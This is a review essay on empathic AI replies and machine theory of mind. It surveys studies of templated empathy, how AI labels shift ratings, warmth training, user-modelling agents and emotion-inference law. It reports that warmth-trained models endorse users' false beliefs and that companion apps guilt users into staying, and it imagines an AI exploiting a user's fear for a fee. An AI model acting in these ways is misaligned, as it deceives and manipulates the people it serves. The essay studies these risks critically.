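In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and freelancers with a background in psychology wrote the rest. Independent raters gave the human replies an average empathy score of 3.71, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Qwen2.5.

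The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 61% of the time. Length can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's lead, because its replies and the human ones both averaged 234 words. The result is typical. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, and another in which 13 of 15 studies did.

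The researchers then looked at how the replies were built. They defined ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience, and marked where each one occurred. Most model replies began with the same pattern, which the researchers wrote as

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

Each letter stands for a tactic. A question mark means that the step is optional, and a plus sign means one or more tactics from the brackets, in any order. A reply to the user with the missing slides might go like this:

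- "I'm so sorry to hear that." (X, expressing emotion)
- "Your slides have vanished an hour before your interview." (P, paraphrasing)
- "Anyone would be worried." (V, validation)
- "You can do this." (E, empowerment)
- "Try looking in your recycle bin." (A, advice; I stands for information)

The rest of the template alternates between encouragement and advice. In a second study, the researchers tested the template on 1,000 more Reddit posts, using newer models and popular comments by Reddit users.

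| Who wrote the replies | Replies that fit the template | How much of a fitting reply it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers with a psychology background | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 | 60–83% | 81–91% |

The researchers developed the template partly by inspecting the first set of model replies, so it was bound to fit those well. Its fit to the newer models' replies is better evidence. According to the Association for Psychological Science, replies like these resemble what counselling courses teach, which may be why the freelancers used the template much more often than Reddit users did.

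The study doesn't show that the template caused the higher scores. Researchers could test this by rearranging human replies to fit the template and seeing whether raters liked them more. Each rater also judged replies to other people's problems. A user who talks to the same assistant every week might tire of a template that a rater hardly notices.

The models seldom asked questions. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo asked one in 6% of its replies, Llama 3.1 in 11% and Qwen2.5 in 1%. They might ask more in a live chat, where someone can answer. But a question may be the best response to an ambiguous remark like "It's fine", and a system that goes straight to sympathy and advice doesn't check whether it has interpreted the remark correctly.

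### The wisdom of the crowd

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), the psychologist Mark Thornton argues that these comparisons show something more mundane than superhuman empathy. When many people independently estimate a quantity, the average is usually more accurate than most of the individual estimates, because the errors cancel out. If 100 people are each typically wrong by 50 kilograms about an animal's weight, and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by 50 / √100 = 5 kilograms.

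Thornton thinks something similar happens when a model learns from millions of people's attempts to comfort each other. One person is too blunt and another talks too much about herself, but these faults have little effect on the typical reply. Comparing a model with one person would then be like comparing the crowd's average guess with one person's.

Averaging would explain why the replies are good without detracting from their quality. It also fits the finding that the models and the freelancers favoured the same tactics, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between how often they used each one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Reddit users told a personal story in 68% of their comments and the models in the first study never did. Developers' later training has probably taught models which human habits to drop.

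Thornton's argument also suggests that such replies will fail when a user's situation is unusual. A reply that suits most people who have lost their slides won't mention a backup, because most of them don't have one. To help this user, the assistant has to notice how her situation differs from theirs.

### What users say about their own conversations

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers and other information workers had 695 conversations with language models and rated the empathy of each reply and of each conversation. The ratings covered seven dimensions, including whether the model understood their feelings, understood their point of view, responded appropriately and kept track of what they had said.

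Users particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and suited their situation. Those who tended to manage their emotions by rethinking a situation wanted less empathy when they discussed personal or work problems.

Conversations with even one poor reply received much lower overall ratings. The poor reply may have spoiled the conversation, or a user who was already dissatisfied may have rated everything lower. Either way, the average quality of a model's replies doesn't reliably predict how a long conversation will go. If 5% of replies are poor and they occur independently, 40% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

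Suh and colleagues also had a language model read 672 of the conversations and predict the user's rating on a five-level scale. It chose the right level 49% of the time, and its predictions correlated with the users' ratings at 0.37. This is better than chance, but what an outside judge sees still differs greatly from what the user experienced. The users' explanations often mentioned expectations they had never expressed in the conversation, so no outside judge could have seen them there.

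### How an AI label changes the same reply

Users also react to who they think is answering. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this separately from the effect of who actually wrote the reply. Participants described a complicated situation in their lives, and either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant wrote a reply. The researchers labelled each reply, sometimes falsely, as coming from one or the other. Recipients then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the reply made them feel understood, validated, cared for and so on.

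cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a statistics course in Korean, reanalyses the study's public data from 455 people. Replies by AI averaged 5.74 and replies by people 5.17. Replies with a human label averaged 5.81 and those with an AI label 5.13, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. The label made about the same difference whoever had written the reply, so we can estimate the average for each combination:

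| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Written by a person | 5.5 | 4.8 |

When replies were correctly labelled, those from AI scored 5.4 and those from people 5.5, so the AI label lowered scores by about as much as the AI's better writing raised them. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, also describe correctly labelled AI and human replies as equivalent. AI replies scored highest when recipients thought a person had written them, which gives companies a reason to deceive their users. Thornton compares empathic AI to a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits may not justify using it.

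In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) confirmed in nine studies with 6,282 people that a reply seems more empathic when it is labelled as human. Participants described an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while the AI or another participant supposedly wrote the reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic, by 0.34 standard deviations.

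In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Stanford student Zhao (2025) repeated this study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 272 participants. The label lowered ratings by 0.47 standard deviations, but both groups still rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average.

In the replication, the AI label clearly lowered participants' ratings of how much the responder shared their feelings and cared about them. Its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and could be due to chance. Rubin and colleagues similarly found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing and caring. An assistant may therefore do better to write "It makes sense that you're worried" than "My heart aches for you."

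Part of the penalty may reflect a general distrust of AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice as more empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more reliable (by 0.28) when it was labelled as coming from a human rather than an AI. Advice labelled as coming from both was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI alone, so doctors who say they used a chatbot might seem less empathic.

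### When people can choose

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are talking to a machine and can decide whether to do so. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies, all truthfully labelled. Across four studies, participants chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time, but gave higher ratings to the AI replies they chose.

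The AI's lead was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It was about 0.2 points when trained crisis responders wrote them or when the researchers used replies that had been picked for their quality.

In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a person or an AI should answer each one. The researchers obtained new replies to up to two of these. Recipients again rated the AI as more empathic and felt more heard by it, by 0.26 points in both cases. But each person compared replies to different situations, and may have given the AI the ones that were easier to answer. The human replies also came from strangers, so we can't tell from this study how AI compares with a friend.

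### What users believe about the machine

Labels have these effects because users also mentalise about the machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as unable to feel or care, and that feeling and caring are usually what make support effective. In Yin and colleagues' public data, participants rated what AI can do. The first 16 participants gave it an average of 5.6 out of 7 for thinking and 2.3 for feeling afraid. Their ratings for understanding feelings averaged 4.4 and ranged from 1 to 7. Sixteen people are too few for a firm estimate, but they evidently disagreed about whether AI can understand feelings.

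Wenger and colleagues' participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than people had put into theirs. They may really have believed this, or they may have answered as if the AI were a person because the question made no sense otherwise. The more effort participants saw in a reply, the more heard they tended to feel, whether it came from the AI or a person, though the link was generally stronger for human replies.

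Such beliefs can change within minutes. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people chatted for eight minutes with one of three versions of a chatbot. Those who had the warm, "relational" version rated it higher on almost every measure, including how much of a mind it had, so a friendly style can apparently make a program seem more capable of feeling.

Believing that no person is listening can also help users open up. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man whose father had died explains that he opened up more to ChatGPT because he didn't feel like a burden. Simulated empathy can irritate some users, however. One participant in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* complained that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying", while another found the chatbot kind despite knowing it was automated.

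A conversation can go wrong when a person is mistaken about what the machine knows. When Zhao asked for a recent emotional experience, one participant wrote, "Asking about natal charts." The participant presumably expected the responder to treat this as an experience, but the model treated it as a request for information and explained what natal charts are. Zhao excluded eight people whose replies had nothing to do with their experiences.

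The user with the missing slides could make a similar mistake. She has no reason to ask the assistant about a backup if she thinks it can't see her files. If she thinks it remembers from last week that her interview is today, she may not mention the interview, and the assistant could miss why she is upset. The assistant can prevent some of these misunderstandings by telling her what it can see, for example, "I can see your files, including a backup of your slides."

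### Warmth and accuracy

Developers who want users to feel understood might train a model to sound warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, then trained five models on the rewritten replies. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend, but leave every fact unchanged.

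The researchers asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed a feeling, a false belief, or both. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

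| What the message contained | Extra wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably refers to particular models and conditions, since half of these averages are below 10 and none is above 12.1. The average increases are still large for models that were wrong only 4% to 35% of the time before the training.

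Several checks suggest that warmth itself made the models less accurate. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models' shorter replies explained little of the difference. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Asking a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

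The models were trained on examples that validated feelings, not beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people tend to validate both when they write, because they often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Raters may also reward pleasant answers over correct ones. If so, a model that learns to be kind could also learn to agree with users, even though nobody asked it to.

In this experiment, recognising a feeling could make the answer worse. The users' sadness changed the warm models' answers, so the models must have detected it in some form. If a warm assistant agreed with the user that her missing slides were gone and told her she would be wonderful without them, she would still hold the false belief causing her fear.

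The researchers added the emotional sentences to test questions, and real users may rarely combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training, and the models in the study are no longer the newest. The result shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but does not establish that it always will. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

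### Replies to people in distress

Mistakes of this kind matter most when a user is in danger. Gueorguieva and colleagues reproduce a reply to someone whose anger at a video game had led to self-harm. The reply expresses sympathy and calls the person's passion for the game understandable, but the extreme reactions and self-harm concerning. It then lists six suggestions, starting with a limit on playing time and ending with a therapist. The reply follows the template closely, sounds caring and has the features that observers like, but it puts the most urgent matter last and includes no question about whether the person is hurt or safe now.

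Validation can also do harm. Researchers have documented chatbots that supported users' delusions or encouraged harmful decisions, according to the Association for Psychological Science. A chatbot can tell a frightened person that their fear is understandable without saying that the threat is real, but a model that has learned to agree may say both.

Developers could miss the problem if they test only whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused such requests about as often as the originals, but gave more wrong medical answers and affirmed more false beliefs. Tests should therefore include messages from users who are both upset and mistaken.

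Developers want their assistants to be personable. OpenAI asks for empathy in its published guidelines for its models, and Anthropic describes a "warm relationship" with users as one of its aims. However, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that it had made the model too agreeable.

Some products try to support users without becoming their only source of comfort. ElliQ, a companion robot designed to reduce loneliness, prompts people to contact family and friends. Desmond Ong, a psychologist who studies empathy and AI, likes this approach because it supports human relationships instead of replacing them. He also worries that people who take every problem to a machine won't learn to handle problems themselves.

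## Whether machines need to mentalise to work smoothly with people

Machines also share roads, kitchens and computer files with people, so they have to fit in with what people do as well as reply to what they say. Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing me, knowing you*, argued that machines need theory of mind to "smoothly share environments built by human beings for human beings". Their main example is a self-driving car near children who are walking to school along the pavement. One child spots an ice cream van across the road and runs towards it, which the car could not have predicted from the way the child was walking.

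### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A machine that shares an environment with people must predict what they will do.
2. It can't do this from their past movements alone, because people change their minds in response to what they think, want and see.
3. To do better, it has to understand how people reason and what their goals and motives are.

Cuzzolin and colleagues conclude that machines need theory of mind and, more broadly, "hot" cognition. Hot cognition is emotional and social thinking, including how a person's emotional state influences their thoughts. Emotion plays no part in "cold" cognition, such as working out a chess move.

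They count theory of mind as part of hot cognition, but much of it has little to do with emotion. To predict where Sally will look for her marble, a machine needs to know only what she believes and what she wants. Predicting what the child will do in the ice cream example also depends mainly on what the child wants and has seen. Excitement might matter too, since an excited child is less likely to check for traffic, but the example doesn't show that the car has to infer excitement.

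They also claim that machines with theory of mind could help people with Alzheimer's disease, depression, autism or schizophrenia, make psychological treatments more effective, and eventually serve as companions for disabled people. They argue that users would trust AI more once they realised that machines could reason as people do.

Some of what they wrote about AI is now out of date. They said there was no benchmark for a program's theory of mind, but researchers have since built many, including SimpleToM and CogToM. They said AI had mostly focused on cold cognition, but language models now outscore people on written tests of emotional intelligence. They treated self-driving cars as prototypes, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. They also doubted that learning alone could produce theory of mind, partly because ToMnet needed so many examples. Language models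 need far more words than any child hears, but they learned to pass many of the standard tests without anyone building in a theory of mind.

### Predicting people without modelling their minds

The first premise is hard to dispute for a car in traffic, although a machine can sometimes reduce how much it needs to predict. The second is also plausible, but the third doesn't follow from it. A machine could use the rest of the scene as well as past movements without inferring anyone's thoughts. If its training data included enough examples of children near ice cream vans, it could learn that children often run into the road there.

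In one of Cuzzolin and colleagues' own examples, people expect an elderly person standing in a hallway to take the lift. Someone could predict this from the person's age and the presence of a lift, without considering what the person believes or wants.

Modelling the child's mind would help most in unusual situations. Let *m* stand for the child's state of mind, such as wanting ice cream and knowing that the van is there. A mentalising car would calculate

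P(runs | scene) = Σ P(runs | m, scene) × P(m | scene),

where Σ means adding up over all the possible states of mind. Suppose a child who has seen the van runs into the road with probability 0.05, and one who hasn't does so with probability 0.001. If 80% of children near a van have seen it, a car that had learned only the overall pattern would put the risk at

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0402.

When a parked bus hides the van from the child, this estimate is about 40 times too high. A car that took into account what the child could see would get it right, even without earlier examples of this arrangement of bus, van and child. A car without a model of minds could also learn to make the correct estimate, but it would need examples of blocked views. So mentalising may reduce the number of examples a car needs.

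Cuzzolin and colleagues cite two results as evidence against relying on learned patterns, but neither shows how well a machine can predict what people will do. In the food truck study, inverse planning agreed with human observers better overall than simple cues did. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof shows a limit on what a machine can learn about people's preferences.

Learning and mentalising may also be less distinct than the argument implies. Developers first train language models only to predict text, yet researchers have found signals for characters' beliefs in the models' activations. A car that learned to predict pedestrians' movements might likewise come to represent what they can see, because this improved its predictions.

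### Learning to predict a user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict a user's next message. The assistant drafts an answer and predicts how the user will reply. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft before the user sees it. During training, the researchers compared each prediction with the reply the user gave, or would have given, to that draft, and used no labels for the user's beliefs or feelings.

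The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a larger model played the user. The table shows the percentages of maths problems solved and programming tests passed, and a score for how closely a document's wording matched what the user wanted.

| Training | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Draft and revise, without training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
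| Draft and revise, with training in prediction | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The total gain in maths is 5.5 percentage points, but only 1.8 of these came from learning to predict replies. The rest came with the routine of drafting and revising. The margins of error are wide, at about 1.7 points for each maths score and 3 for each coding score. Still, training in prediction also helped in a second set of comparisons, where the assistant had no incentive to save the user effort, and reduced the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

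This is theory of mind only in a loose sense. The assistant might predict "You forgot the second condition" by working out what the user wants, or by learning that people often send such messages after incomplete answers. Either may be enough for this kind of task. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method with real people, whose replies may be harder to predict than those of another language model.

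### Asking people or following conventions

A machine could ask people what they want instead of inferring it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a question would burden the user and how much harm a wrong guess would do. If a question would take one minute of a user's time and settle the matter, and a wrong guess would waste ten minutes, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10%.

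Zeng and colleagues trained an assistant that could choose to ask a question before drafting. After training, it never asked questions in maths, where the problem was fully stated. Questions made up 3% of its choices in coding and 33% in writing, where the request left most of the document open. When the researchers changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell on all three tasks. Asking helps when the user has information the assistant lacks, but only takes up the user's time when the answer is already clear.

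People may also dislike questions that do no measurable harm. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) cites a study in which a robot's questions about people's intentions felt to them like interruptions, although the questions didn't interfere with their performance.

Asking doesn't remove the need for some model of the user either, because the assistant has to recognise that it is unsure what she wants and choose a question that would settle it. The user with the missing slides can't ask for the backup because she doesn't know it exists, and she has already answered a question about her feelings with "It's fine." In other cases the system can't ask at all, such as when a car encounters a running child.

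The car could follow a fixed rule, such as slowing down near every ice cream van. Its stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / 2a,

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* how hard it brakes. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the car has less need to know whether a child will run.

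This makes the road safer but slows the journey, because the car brakes even when no child is interested in the van. Following conventions can therefore replace much mentalising, as it does between people, if users accept some delay. The case for theory of mind is stronger when a machine must be both safe and quick, or when no convention covers the situation.

### Teams that work in real time

The most direct test of the argument is to have people work with two versions of a machine, one with a model of its partner and one without. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with a cooking game in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*. "Mutual" theory of mind means the person and the machine each form a model of the other and adjust to it.

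A person and an AI agent made burgers together in a kitchen, where each depended on the other for ingredients. The agent used GPT-4o mini. One version regularly wrote down what it inferred about the person from their actions and messages, and used this to adjust its plans. The other version skipped this step. The analysis covered 68 people, who played three games with each version without knowing how the two differed. The researchers also varied who could send messages. These are the average best scores:

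| Who could send messages | Agent without a user model | Agent with a user model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The user model made no significant difference to the scores. But when the agent had one, people agreed more strongly that it understood them, by about a third of a standard deviation. They judged this mainly from its actions, such as whether it avoided tasks they were already doing.

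Teams in which both sides could send messages had the lowest scores. Most people sent fewer than one message per game because they were busy cooking, and many found it hard to pay attention to the agent's messages. In fast work, messages can hinder a team more than they help, and watching what a partner does may be enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tested both versions with a scripted partner. The version with a user model scored 136 on average and the other 115.5, which they call a significant improvement. But each version played only ten games, and the scores varied a lot. By a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If the benefit is real, human players may have hidden it by adapting to whichever agent they had.

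Amitai and colleagues studied a simpler game. A person walks to one of four stations, and an agent has to work out which one so it can bring the right tool. The agent starts by treating the stations as equally likely. Whenever the person moves away from a station, the agent multiplies that station's probability by 0.05, then rescales all four so they add up to 1. One step away from three of the stations raises the probability of the fourth from 0.25 to 0.87, and a second raises it to 0.99. The agent commits to a station once its probability passes 0.95, so two such steps are enough.

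The researchers tested whether showing people the agent's guesses helped. Among 279 participants, those who could see the guesses finished in about the same number of steps and amount of time as those who couldn't (p = 0.965 and p = 0.928, so the small differences could easily be due to chance). Overall satisfaction didn't differ significantly either. In written comments, people who saw the guesses described more deliberate attempts to guide the agent. The agent inferred the person's goal in every version of the game, so these results don't show whether inferring the goal was itself useful.

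Studies of robots show a similar difference between what people feel and what they achieve. According to *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), people generally consider robots that reason about human beliefs more helpful, trustworthy and socially competent. But a robot's explanations don't always improve people's understanding or decisions.

An agent could also help a team of people understand each other. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* used chat records from 29 teams of five, whose members often failed to make full use of what their teammates told them. An agent that modelled the members' minds could generate interventions that would make the team perform better than people alone, but this is a prediction, because the records came from teams made up only of people.

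### Assistants and coding agents

The largest gains are in software that has to remember what a particular user likes. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a profile of the user. After each session, the second agent records what the user wanted, how they communicate and which coding practices they prefer. The coding agent can consult the second agent when an instruction is vague.

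The pair solved 63.4% of 500 programming problems with deliberately vague instructions, and the coding agent alone solved 51.9%. On a second test, which also required learning the simulated user's preferences from earlier sessions, the pair solved 59.7% and the coding agent alone 18.1%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% for this test.) Both sets of figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.

The second test was bound to favour an agent that uses past sessions, so part of the gain may come from memory. The researchers also tested an agent that could search the raw records. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching them lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%, which suggests that the summary of the user was more useful than the records. But a separate model wrote and applied that summary, which left the coding agent to work on the code. When a single agent did both jobs, it solved about 27%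 of 100 problems in a preliminary test.

Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions as they were and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how much the system helped. Typical suggestions were to add tests for a new function or to keep edits small. A colleague with a good list of a developer's habits could have made such suggestions without much insight into the developer's mind.

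Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, asked whether techniques that raise scores on theory of mind tests also make an assistant more useful. They tried two kinds of prompt and two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B, and all but one of these on GPT-4o. The techniques raised the models' test scores, but in simulated collaboration on maths, physics and moral questions, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 82.6% and 83.4%, compared with 83.2% before. Llama's fell slightly, from 71.4% to between 69.6% and 71.0%. The techniques didn't significantly improve coding or document editing either.

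The techniques helped more with emotional support. On one set of counselling conversations, GPT-4o's average score across seven qualities rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. Its largest gains were in listening (0.49) and empathy (0.39). But training lowered Llama's ethics score by as much as 0.40 points.

The researchers also had 100 people talk through problems such as a job crisis and rank the different versions' replies. People showed no reliable preference among the versions of GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94), so the gains in simulated counselling were apparently too small for users to notice.

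This is evidence that a higher score on theory of mind tests doesn't automatically make an assistant better. It doesn't show that assistants can manage without theory of mind, because both models already had some before the researchers tried to improve it. The techniques were also designed for stories about other people, and both models are now old.

### Negotiating with another speaker

Understanding the other side could matter more when goals conflict. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models act out situations such as two friends on a cold camping trip with one blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. Before speaking, a model could write down its own state of mind and its guesses about the other's.

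The researchers also trained a version called ToMA. It generated several possible mental states and replies, simulated how the conversation would continue after each, and learned from those that best served both speakers' goals. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest situations, scored by GPT-5 mini.

| Version | Goals achieved (0 to 10) | Effect on the relationship (−5 to 5) |
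|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.26 | 0.58 |
| Writes down mental states first | 5.86 | 2.17 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.70 | 1.36 |
| Trained on mental states and replies (ToMA) | 6.32 | 2.33 |

Just writing down mental states raised the relationship score by 1.59 points, more than training on replies did. Training on both mental states and replies raised the goal score by about another half a point.

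In these conversations, both speakers were the same version of the model, so each had a partner that also considered the other's state of mind. When ToMA spoke to an ordinary model instead, its advantage over a model that only wrote down mental states ranged from zero to 0.55 points on its own goals, depending on the partner's size. A smaller version of ToMA sometimes did worse, perhaps because it was too accommodating to a partner that didn't do the same.

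Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5 mini's reasons for its scores, but every speaker in the study was a language model, so the study did not test how ToMA negotiates with people.

### When the person does the adapting

People can make up for a machine's limited understanding by working out what it needs to be told. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone got about 56% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%.

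Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after allowing for question difficulty and user ability. Llama helped this much even though Llama alone performed worse than people. Users who were better at taking another's perspective did better with AI, but no better when working alone. The same user also got better answers when they took the chatbot's perspective more.

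This can mean remembering what the chatbot doesn't know. Northeastern University reports that some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others said they were bad at maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a twelve-year-old.

The researchers didn't assign people to be good or bad at perspective-taking, so something else about these users may explain part of the link. But the result suggests that people and machines can work well together while the person does much of the mentalising. This would be a poor arrangement for someone who is frightened or confused, because they may struggle to explain what they need when they most need help.

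### Gains from modelling beliefs and feelings

None of these experiments compares a machine that models only beliefs with one that models only feelings. Most of their user models represent goals and preferences, such as which burger to make, which station to walk to, or how to write code. These belong to cognitive theory of mind, but they are easier to infer than a false belief. The user with the missing slides has an ordinary goal. The assistant could identify it and still fail to mention the backup, because it hadn't realised that she didn't know the backup existed.

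The evidence that modelling feelings helps is weaker. Gong and colleagues found that their techniques improved emotional support but not practical tasks, and suggest that support depends more on emotions and desires. But the techniques covered thoughts as well as feelings, so the gains could have come from either. In Hwang and colleagues' study, ToMA wrote more about intentions and less about emotions than the untrained model did, and it achieved more of its goals. Intentions may therefore matter more in negotiation, although the training may also have taught ToMA to neglect emotions that would have mattered to a real person.

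A better experiment would give each person an assistant that tracks their beliefs, their feelings, both or neither. All four types of assistant should have the same memory and processing time. Researchers could then measure how well the work went, how understood people felt and how often the assistant was wrong about them.

For now, the claim that machines need theory of mind for shared work in general is too strong. Simple goal inference, good habits and a cooperative human partner are often enough. A model of the user is most useful when instructions are vague and the machine can learn from past sessions, or when the user lacks a fact that the machine has.

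### Health care and trust

The claims about health care remain mostly untested. Cuzzolin and colleagues describe home robots that improved autistic children's maths and social skills. Those robots adapted their games to how engaged the child appeared, and the researchers planned to add states such as confusion and excitement later, so the improvements came before any attempt at a fuller theory of mind. Gong and colleagues' counselling scores measure the quality of replies, not whether anyone's health improved.

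The prediction about trust has more support, since people rate machines that seem to understand them more favourably, but trust is useful only if the machine deserves it. In Zhou and colleagues' second test, the simulated user was highly satisfied despite an unsolved problem in 21.5% of cases with the user model and 8.8% without it. After reading 44 of these cases, they concluded that the simulated users had rewarded careful work and clear communication and had not been misled about the outcome, though a busy human might not check as closely.

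### Manipulation, privacy and mistakes

A machine that can work out what frightens someone can be used to comfort or exploit them. Hwang and colleagues warn that modelling people's minds could help with scams, political persuasion and deceptive social media accounts. For example, a system could offer to recover the user's missing slides for a fee, timing the offer for when she is most afraid. The researchers recommend that such systems identify themselves as AI and avoid human names and faces.

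In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that popular companion apps often put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye, by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. An app can do this without inferring anything about a particular user, because guilt works on many people. With accurate affective theory of mind, it could choose the appeal most likely to work on each user.

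User models also create a record that other people might want to see. Zhou and colleagues' system keeps complete past sessions, an analysis of each session, including the user's emotional state, and an overall profile. An employer could use this record to find out which developers were frustrated or slow. The researchers recommend asking for consent, telling users what the system stores, keeping as little as possible and letting users delete their data. They also suggest keeping the profile on the user's device.

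Mistakes can last longer when a machine stores them. If an assistant wrongly concludes that a user likes blunt answers, it may be blunt with her for months. Zhou and colleagues found that successful suggestions usually came with a stated confidence of 90% to 95%, while unsuccessful ones often came with around 70%. When its stated confidence is low, a system could ask the user before acting on a guess, or leave the guess out of her profile.

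### Legal rules on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use webcams to check whether staff are bored, but may use a system that detects tired drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Lawmakers doubted that emotion-inferring systems were reliable and were concerned about the power employers and schools have over the people they watch.

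The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and the way someone types. The European Commission's guidelines treat the content of written text differently. A workplace assistant that inferred fear from a user's face would fall under the ban, but one that inferred it from the words "It's fine" and a missing file probably would not, even though the text might reveal just as much. In other settings, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk but does not ban it. The Act also prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm.

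China's internet regulator took a different approach in its December 2025 draft rules for companion apps and other human-like services. The draft required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to step in if users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. If a user spoke of suicide, a person was to take over the conversation. The draft also required providers to protect users' privacy, which is difficult for a service that has to monitor their moods.

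The two sets of rules mostly cover different situations. A worker can't easily refuse an employer's camera, while someone who confides in a companion app may have nobody else to notice that they are in danger. The Chinese draft comes closer to Cuzzolin and colleagues' view that machines need to understand feelings, but it requires this to protect the user, not to make the conversation run smoothly.

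## Whether current AI systems possess theory of mind

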